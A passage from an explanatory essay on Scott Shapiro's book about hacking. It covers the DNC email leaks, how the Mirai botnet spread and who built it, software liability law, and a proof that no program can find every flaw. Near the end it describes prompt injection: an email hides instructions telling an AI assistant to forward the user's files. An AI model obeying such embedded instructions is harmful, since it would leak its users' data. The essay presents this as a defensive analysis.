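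The officers sent much of the material to WikiLeaks. On July 6 WikiLeaks had asked them for anything related to Clinton before the party's convention, where it expected her to win over supporters of her rival Bernie Sanders. On July 22, three days before the convention, it released more than 20,000 stolen emails and other documents. In one email, a party finance official proposed using Sanders's supposed atheism against him. The public broadcaster WILL reported that the leaks led the DNC's chairwoman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, to resign. WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails on October 7 and published about 33 batches before the election.

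Nobody knows whether this changed the election's outcome. Good Morning America quoted the Justice Department's statement that there was "no allegation" of any effect on the vote count or the result, but that does not rule out an effect.

### Spying, interference and war

As Ghosh explains in Jotwell, Shapiro holds that international law accepts spying between states. On that view, Cozy Bear broke American law but no international rule, and the same would have been true of Fancy Bear if it had kept the emails to itself. But Shapiro argues that Fancy Bear violated the norm against interfering in another country's elections by releasing the emails.

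Shapiro doesn't count either operation as war, because he thinks war requires "kinetic effects," meaning physical harm to people or property. Hacking a hospital system so that patients die would qualify, and so would an attack on a power grid that made trains crash. He theorizes that Russia stays below this threshold and limits itself to hacking when it quarrels with a stronger nuclear power such as the United States, but uses bombs and tanks against a weaker neighbor such as Ukraine.

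Shapiro admits that the rules are vague and recommends treaties or "clubs" of states that would develop clearer ones. The rule against interference most needs clarifying, because international lawyers usually define unlawful intervention as coercion and disagree about whether publishing genuine emails coerces anyone.

Ghosh objects that the physical test leaves out damage to reputation, fear of terrorism and the mental stress of threatened hacks. These harms are real, but Shapiro's scheme doesn't make every hack that causes them lawful, since he condemns the DNC leak even though it injured nobody. There is also a good reason to keep the definition of war narrow. A state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defense, so a definition that included fear or embarrassment would give states more excuses to attack each other.

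The objection has more force in borderline cases. In April 2015 Fancy Bear forced the French television channel TV5Monde off the air, and the station needed 24 hours to restore its service fully. Nobody was hurt, but the attack did much more than steal information, and it had nothing to do with an election. Ghosh suggests that treaties could cover the harms the test leaves out, though he doubts they would achieve much, given the record of the 1928 pact outlawing war. (Shapiro and Hathaway rate that pact much more highly.)

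### How Mirai worked

On October 21, 2016, two weeks after the first Podesta release, Shapiro opened his laptop and found that the New York Times, Twitter and CNN were offline. The cause was a botnet running a version of a program called Mirai. Greenberg's *The Mirai Confessions* opens with this scene.

Mirai infected routers, security cameras, video recorders and other household devices. Bursztein (2017), in *Inside Mirai the infamous IoT Botnet*, explains how it spread. Each infected device tried random internet addresses to find others that accepted remote logins. It then tried up to 64 common factory-set combinations of username and password, which many owners had never changed. When one worked, the infected device reported the address to a central server, and the newly found device received its own copy of Mirai. Morris's worm also guessed passwords, but Morris could not control it after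 releasing it, whereas Mirai's operators could send orders to every infected device through their command servers.

The orders were to flood a chosen target with traffic from all the devices at once, a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Some floods filled the target's connection with junk data. Others requested web pages faster than the target could produce them, or opened more connections than it could track. No single device had to be powerful. The French hosting company OVH reported an attack of one terabit (a trillion bits) per second from 145,000 devices, or about 7 megabits per second each, roughly the data rate of one high-definition video stream. The owner of a hijacked camera might notice nothing, and its maker lost nothing, so neither had much reason to pay for security.

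*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), which Bursztein co-wrote, reconstructed seven months of the botnet's history. The researchers used decoy machines to record its login attempts and internet-wide scans to identify the infected devices. They took apart copies of Mirai to find the addresses of its command servers, then measured how often infected devices looked up those addresses.

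The infection started on August 1 from a single address and at first doubled every 76 minutes. At that rate, one infected device becomes 65,536 in about 20 hours, and the researchers counted more than 65,000 by the end of the first day. The total peaked at about 600,000 in November. By then many groups were running their own versions, and one version also exploited a flaw in home routers. The peak therefore overstates both how many devices Mirai's creators controlled and how many were infected through factory passwords alone.

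### Minecraft, Rutgers and protection money

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman wrote Mirai. They were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017. Their business grew out of the computer game Minecraft. Brian Krebs, who had investigated the Hilton hack, reported on his site KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that a large Minecraft server could earn its owner $50,000 a month or more. Players soon left a server that went down, so owners were easy to extort.

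Jha had run Minecraft servers and suffered such attacks before deciding to sell protection against them. He and White ran ProTraf Solutions. Robert Coelho, an executive at a competitor, told Krebs that ProTraf attacked his company repeatedly in 2015. Coelho warned his customers that ProTraf was responsible, but some moved to it anyway because the outages were costing them money. This part of the story relies largely on Coelho, who was hardly neutral. But Krebs named Jha as Mirai's author eleven months before Jha pleaded guilty.

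Jha also attacked Rutgers, where he was a student. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* dates these attacks from November 2014 to September 2016. The attacks shut down the server that controlled access to the site for assignments, sometimes for days. Prospect reports that Jha's botnet got him out of a calculus exam before it disrupted Minecraft. But he and his partners didn't create Mirai until the summer of 2016, so he must have used something else for most of the Rutgers attacks.

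In September 2016 Mirai hit Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, by far the largest of the 269 attacks the site had recorded since 2012. Akamai stopped protecting the site, which was offline for nearly four days. On September 30 Jha published Mirai's source code on a hacker forum under the name Anna-Senpai. Researchers later found 33 sets of command servers that shared no infrastructure.

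### Who attacked Dyn

The October 21 attack targeted Dyn, a New Hampshire company that translated website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and others were still running, but many people's browsers couldn't find them. A state seemed a plausible culprit because the US government had formally accused Russia of the Democratic hacks two weeks before, and the presidential election was less than three weeks away.

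The attackers were gamers. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the same botnet's other targets were all related to gaming, and Bursztein concluded that the famous websites were collateral damage. The U.S. Department of Justice confirmed this in December 2020 in *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. The defendant, a minor at the time of the attack, had built a variant of Mirai with others and had tried to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Sony estimated its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue.

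Some accounts blur the difference between these attackers and Mirai's three authors, whose contribution to the Dyn outage was to publish the code three weeks earlier. OODA Loop's *The Mirai Botnet Was Part of a College Student Minecraft Scheme* (2017) reprints a WIRED passage that correctly gives Minecraft as the authors' motive but credits them with a botnet that attacked key internet services in the fall of 2016.

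### Mirai's descendants

Other people were still building on that code a decade later. Aisuru, a botnet derived from it, appeared in late 2024. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated that it had infected between one and four million devices. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* links Aisuru to an attack of 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025, about fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. A variant called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, many of them unofficial Android TV boxes, and could reach devices that a home router would normally shield.

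KrebsOnSecurity reported in October 2025 that Aisuru's operators had also begun renting out hijacked devices as proxies, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Some of the demand came from companies collecting data for AI projects. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described another botnet of this kind in August 2026.

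In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). The effect is hard to judge. A report from Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from such attacks, implies that it blocked about 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter. The number rose sixfold to 805 in the second quarter, just after the takedown, then fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) suggested that the takedown might explain the fall. Mirai-type traffic from August alone made up about a fifth of the network-level attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter.

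### Diverting young hackers

Many of the people behind these botnets are still very young. Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old in May 2026 on suspicion of running Kimwolf, and Krebs's sources described the other main suspect as a 15-year-old living in Germany. Shapiro argues that programs to divert such people from crime are an excellent social investment. He relies partly on the work of Alice Hutchings, a Cambridge researcher. Ghosh reports that she found, through surveys and fieldwork, that hackers see themselves as moral agents with a sense of justice and purpose. If she is right, a program could appeal to that sense and offer legitimate work that satisfies it.

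In September 2018 a federal judge in Alaska sentenced each of Mirai's three creators to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, which included work with the FBI, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. A court in New Jersey later gave Jha six months of home confinement for the Rutgers attacks and ordered him to pay $8.6 million. WIRED's *The Mirai Confessions* (2023) recounts how all three ended up working for the Alaskan FBI agent who had tracked them down.

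Their story is weaker evidence for diversion than it looks. Between December 2016 and February 2017, after giving up Mirai, Jha and Norman infected more than 100,000 other devices and used them mainly for advertising fraud. Krebs publicly named Jha in the middle of this period. The three reformed only after the FBI caught them and they faced possible prison terms. The FBI also can't hire every young hacker it catches. Cameron LaCroix, the Hilton hacker, returned to crime after his time in a juvenile facility. That contrast is suggestive, but the cases differ in too many ways to show which treatment works better.

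*Booting the Booters* (2019), which Hutchings wrote with Ben Collier and others, offers better evidence. It examined "booter" services, which sell DDoS attacks cheaply to people who couldn't carry them out themselves. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search ads warning people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks in the United States kept rising. Highly publicized court cases had no consistent effect. This supports Shapiro's view that society can influence hackers' motives, and at low cost, although the ads reached customers and not skilled programmers like Jha.

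Results in 2026 were less encouraging. In Operation PowerOFF, 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of these services, and Cloudflare thought this might explain why attacks declined after April. But the number of network-level attacks Cloudflare blocked daily rose from about 128,000 in the first half of the year to about 197,000 in the third quarter. Most were the short, small attacks that booters typically sell.

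## Shapiro's remedies and his proof that no program can find every flaw

When Shapiro began his research, he was open to technical answers to hacking, including stronger encryption, national firewalls and even a rebuilt internet. By the end he had decided that no technology would be enough, and he called his concluding chapter "The Death of Solutionism." The social critic Evgeny Morozov coined the term *solutionism* for the belief that technology can solve social problems. Shapiro told IEEE Spectrum that computer security is especially prone to it because people are always looking for the next generation of firewall or intrusion detector. He thinks such products don't change the incentives that produced the security flaws.

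Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for the Diplomatic Courier, thinks it may be too early to declare solutionism dead. He argues that no reform of upcode will make people less gullible, but that a well-designed system can limit the damage they do. His example is Apple, which vets programs before it admits them to its App Store. Shapiro could accept most of this, since he objects to the idea that a product will be enough on its own. He advises ordinary users to turn on two-factor authentication, which is a technical fix, and Apple's vetting is as much a company policy as a technology.

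### Pathways and payments

Shapiro's proposals for reducing cybercrime concern pathways into it, payments for it and penalties for vulnerable software. For pathways, he mainly proposes the diversion programs for young hackers described above.

Ghosh writes in Jotwell that Shapiro wants states to regulate cryptocurrency jointly, because it lets criminals collect money across borders. Huminski considers this a proven approach and points out that the gangster Al Capone went to prison for tax evasion. Some recent evidence supports it. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell by about 35 percent in 2024, to roughly $814 million, and cited police action and victims' refusal to pay as reasons. But pressure on payments works only against people who want money, and Morris, Dark Avenger and the GRU had other motives.

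### Why software makers rarely pay

Shapiro's third and most ambitious target is penalties. A business harmed by faulty software usually can't sue the maker, although someone who falls off a faulty ladder can. Shapiro explained to IEEE Spectrum that American courts generally don't let people sue for negligence when their only loss is economic, and most losses from hacking are economic. Software licenses also usually disclaim responsibility. He sees a cultural reason too, the fear that regulation will stifle new technology. Carmakers received the same leniency until the 1960s, when Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped bring about safety rules.

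Regulators do little to fill the gap. Shapiro told Syed (2023), in *Living in a World of Cyber Threats and God Bots*, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that mislead customers about security, but that the real problem is the insecurity itself. This understates the FTC's power. In 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court held that the FTC could also treat poor security as an unfair practice. Still, the FTC can bring only a few such cases. Syed cites an IBM survey in which 57 percent of breached organizations passed the cost on to customers, while 51 percent spent more on security.

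Suppose a software maker could add a missing length check, like the one the finger service lacked, for $50,000. Without the check, there is a 5 percent chance that an attack will cost customers $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. A maker that bears none of this loss saves $50,000 by leaving the check out. If it is liable and has to compensate its customers, adding the check is much cheaper. In Tanium's *Best New (Cyber) Read*, Shapiro predicts that liability would lead managers to give programmers different instructions.

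Courts already use this comparison. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But nobody knows these probabilities well for software. Huminski doubts that insurers could build reliable risk tables, and he expects that any law would need a test of reasonableness, since no company can find every flaw.

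The problem is therefore where to set the standard. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) points to a proposal by Jim Dempsey of Stanford, who found that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification all lead to the same question: "How buggy is too buggy?" Dempsey would make companies liable for a list of well-known, avoidable faults, but protect them from liability for flaws that are harder to detect if they had followed good development practices. This seems more workable than a general duty to write secure code, because a court can check a product against a list.

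It may also reduce a constitutional problem. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* objects that a legal duty of care would dictate how people write software, and that writing software is speech under the First Amendment. A rule about what a finished product does is less open to this objection than a rule about how programmers work, though it would probably still face a challenge.

Ghosh objects that liability is really aimed at downcode, and he asks whether upcode reforms are just ways of identifying the changes that downcode needs. The distinction between upcode and downcode survives this objection, because people follow the liability rule and machines follow the program. Shapiro's theory even predicts that a change in one will produce a change in the other. But the objection weakens Shapiro's slogan that cybersecurity is not an engineering problem, because a legislature that wants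 to list avoidable faults must rely on engineers to identify them.

### The law in Europe and the United States

In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable for failing to supply security updates, and a hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce what it owes.

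However, the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. If a virus like Eddie had corrupted a home user's files, the user might have had a claim under such a rule. Paris Hilton probably would not, unless she could show psychological injury, because the loss of privacy alone doesn't count. Sony could not have recovered the revenue it lost in the Dyn attack. The directive removes the need to prove negligence but keeps much of the limit on economic claims that Shapiro criticizes.

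The EU's Cyber Resilience Act relies on regulators instead of lawsuits. Makers of connected products must ship them with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, they have also had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Limiting the rule to "known" vulnerabilities is a practical answer to Dempsey's question, since makers don't have to find every flaw. It is too early to tell whether either law has made software safer.

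American policy has moved away from holding software companies responsible for security. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 proposed shifting liability to companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, which Shapiro called a major step. Congress has not enacted software liability, which Pell and Dempsey (2024) noted is called the "third rail" of cybersecurity policy. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal suppliers to submit evidence of secure development. President Trump removed that requirement in June, and in January 2026 the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to ask suppliers for assurances.

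A California law on device passwords offers a small test of Shapiro's approach. Since 2020 it has required manufacturers to give each device its own password or make the owner choose one before first use. In Marshall's *Author Scott J. Shapiro explains the role of ‘upcode’ in famous hacks*, an interview for the password company 1Password, Shapiro credits the law with essentially eliminating the problem behind Mirai in the United States. His claim is too strong if the problem is botnets. Krebs reported in October 2025 that Aisuru, the Mirai descendant, drew most of its power from devices on American networks, including those of AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. But Aisuru's operators also exploited other flaws, so the law may well have reduced the password problem while attackers moved on to different ones.

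### The proof

In his epilogue, Shapiro argues that nobody could build what he calls a magic app, a program that checks other programs for vulnerabilities and is never wrong. He adapts Turing's proof that some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method.

For simplicity, let a program count as vulnerable if it can erase its user's files, and as safe otherwise. Suppose there is a harmless checker, *C*, that reads the text of any program, always finishes, and always correctly answers "safe" or "vulnerable." A programmer could then write a program, *D*, that obtains a copy of its own text, by the method von Neumann used for his self-copying machine, and runs *C* on it. If *C* answers "vulnerable," *D* stops and does nothing else. If *C* answers "safe," *D* erases the user's files.

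If *C* reports that *D* is safe, *D* erases the files, so it is vulnerable. If *C* reports that *D* is vulnerable, *D* does nothing, so it is safe. Either way *C* is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is right about every program, so no such checker can exist.

More computing power does not help, because the argument does not depend on how *C* works. Strictly speaking, the argument applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, too many to check in practice.

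### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that always answers, is never wrong and works on every program. Engineers can give up any one of these requirements. For example, a checker could reject every program that uses *gets*, the routine that let Morris overflow the finger service's buffer. It would reject some harmless programs and miss other kinds of flaw, but it would catch every flaw caused by *gets*.

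Lippard makes this objection in general terms. He agrees that no system can find all bugs, but says this doesn't rule out finding many, eliminating whole classes of them or building specialized systems with verifiable security properties. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic, concluding from the same mathematics that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. That may describe large, changing systems well, but undecidability alone does not establish it for any particular program, since some short programs plainly have no flaws.

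Google's experience with Android supports Lippard on classes of flaws. Google has written more and more of its new Android code in languages that prevent most memory errors, including overflows like the one Morris exploited. The share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. This was a technical solution to a large part of the problem, though managers had to decide to adopt it.

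The history of certified systems is also disputed. In the 1980s the US government's National Computer Security Center graded systems for security, with A1 as the highest grade. Shapiro illustrates the drawbacks of certification with the VAX VMM Security Kernel. Its developers worked in a closed laboratory and kept their development machine in a separate locked room protected by a cage. The system took a decade to build and reached test sites in late 1989, but its maker, DEC, canceled it in March 1990.

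Lippard thinks Shapiro picked the wrong example. Honeywell's SCOMP, short for Secure Communications Processor, earned an A1 rating in 1985. Its developers later moved its operating system to other hardware, and several military-grade communications gateways used it. The rating required a mathematical specification of the system's design, a proof that the design met its security policy, and strict control over changes and distribution, but not a proof about every line of the finished code. In 2009 researchers in Australia went further with seL4, the core of an operating system, and proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C did what their specification required, assuming the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

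SCOMP shows that a company could complete a highly secure system with the methods of the time. It is weaker evidence about whether ordinary customers would have bought one, since its main use was military. Together, the two examples suggest that the obstacle was often commercial, which fits Shapiro's account of markets better than it fits his impossibility proof.

Shapiro has himself worked on verifying particular programs. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), which he wrote with the Yale computer scientist Ruzica Piskac and others, describes a tool for investigating harmful decisions by automated systems. The paper states that verification is impossible in general, but the tool avoids this difficulty by translating one specific program into a restricted kind of logic in which a computer can answer every question.

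The paper's example is a self-driving car that enters an intersection without the right of way and hits a car that had signaled a turn but went straight. An investigator can ask whether a different signal could have made the self-driving car wait. The answer is yes for a reasonable car, but no for an impatient one or one designed to cause crashes. To tell the last two apart, the investigator can ask whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signaling. Only the malicious car would have waited, in order to lure the other driver into its path. The answers help a court judge how blameworthy the car's controller is. The paper doesn't treat the car as responsible, and it leaves the legal consequences to policymakers.

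### AI and the search for flaws

Shapiro told Syed that AI has three roles in security: attacker, defender and target. His example of an attack was "god bots," chatbots that claim to speak for God and could tell believers to send someone cryptocurrency. He said defenders had already used AI to detect intrusions for over a decade.

Defenders now also use AI to find and repair flaws. The US defense research agency DARPA ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and correctly patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In April 2026 Mozilla reported that its latest version of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla argued that a program's defects are finite and that defenders would soon be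 able to find them all.

The proof doesn't contradict this hope, because Firefox is one program and the proof concerns all programs. But it does mean that no general checker could confirm that the search was complete. Firefox also changes every few weeks, and new code brings new flaws. Lippard sees a more lasting benefit in using language models to write specifications and proofs, which would make A1-style systems cheaper to produce.

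AI systems also have a flaw of their own, *prompt injection*, which Shapiro mentioned to Syed as one way to exploit them. An attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's files. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared this with SQL injection in a post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping instructions and data apart, but they can't do this with a language model, which receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between them. The agency warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and advised them to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

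This strongly supports Shapiro's claim that code-data ambiguity is permanent, and it comes from a technology the book barely discusses. Engineers dealt with the ambiguity in older systems by reducing the harm it could do, and the agency's advice is similar.

### Do simple precautions still work?

Shapiro bases his advice to ordinary people on the economics of crime. He told Syed that cybercrime is a high-volume, low-margin business, so attackers won't bother with people who make things a little harder for them. He told Carroll that most people "just have to be faster than the next guy." Journalists, executives and other valuable targets need professional help.

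Automation changes this calculation. Suppose an attack on a fairly careful person succeeds once in a hundred tries and brings in $200, so each try is worth $2 on average. If a try takes $20 worth of a criminal's time, the criminal will look for an easier target. If an AI system can do it for ten cents, the careful person is worth attacking too, and being more careful than other people no longer helps. But a precaution that cuts the success rate to one in 10,000 lowers the value of a try to two cents, which makes the attack unprofitable again.

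The evidence from late 2026 fits this distinction. CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen a noticeable increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks quicker, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and it judged that good security practice would stop almost all of them. So Shapiro's recommended precautions still seem sound, although his reason for them is weaker. People now need defenses that block an attack, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates. His advice to avoid links from strangers helps less when AI can imitate someone the victim knows.

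He also argued to IEEE Spectrum that a country like the United States is hard to attack all at once, because its computers run so many different systems, versions and network configurations. The Morris worm, for example, could infect only two kinds of machine. This protection depends partly on how much work it takes to adapt an attack to each system, and AI is likely to reduce that work. Attackers would still need a flaw in every system they wanted to enter, and the attacks the British agency described were not of this kind. The argument is weaker than it was in 2023, but no attack has yet shown it to be wrong.

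### AI and flaws in the law

In November 2023, Shapiro told an audience that the threat of generative AI to human survival was hyperbolic, according to FSU Law's *A Conversation with Scott Shapiro on Cyber Espionage and the Future of AI* (2023). TalksOnLaw's *Professor Scott J. Shapiro* records that he co-founded a laboratory at Yale for automating legal reasoning, and that in 2024 and 2025 he advised the US government's cybersecurity agency on AI ethics.

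In recent statements, Shapiro extends the idea of hacking from downcode to upcode. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a summary of an interview with him, reports his view that people can "break" a legal system without violating it, by using it in a way its designers did not intend. He cites the clothing company J.Crew, which used the wording of its debt agreements against its creditors. Lawyers have always looked for such openings, but AI could search contracts and statutes for them on a large scale. The same tools can help people comply with the law, and Shapiro regards this dual use as inevitable.

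Shapiro says the main weakness of generative AI in legal work is that it makes things up, and for some kinds of law he favors a more reliable technology. His company translates detailed rules, such as those on employee benefits, into formal logic, and a theorem-proving program then works out what follows from them and shows its reasoning. But he warns against using this method where the law relies on open-ended standards, such as negligence. The reform he most wants from Congress, a legal duty to take reasonable care in writing software, would be such a standard.
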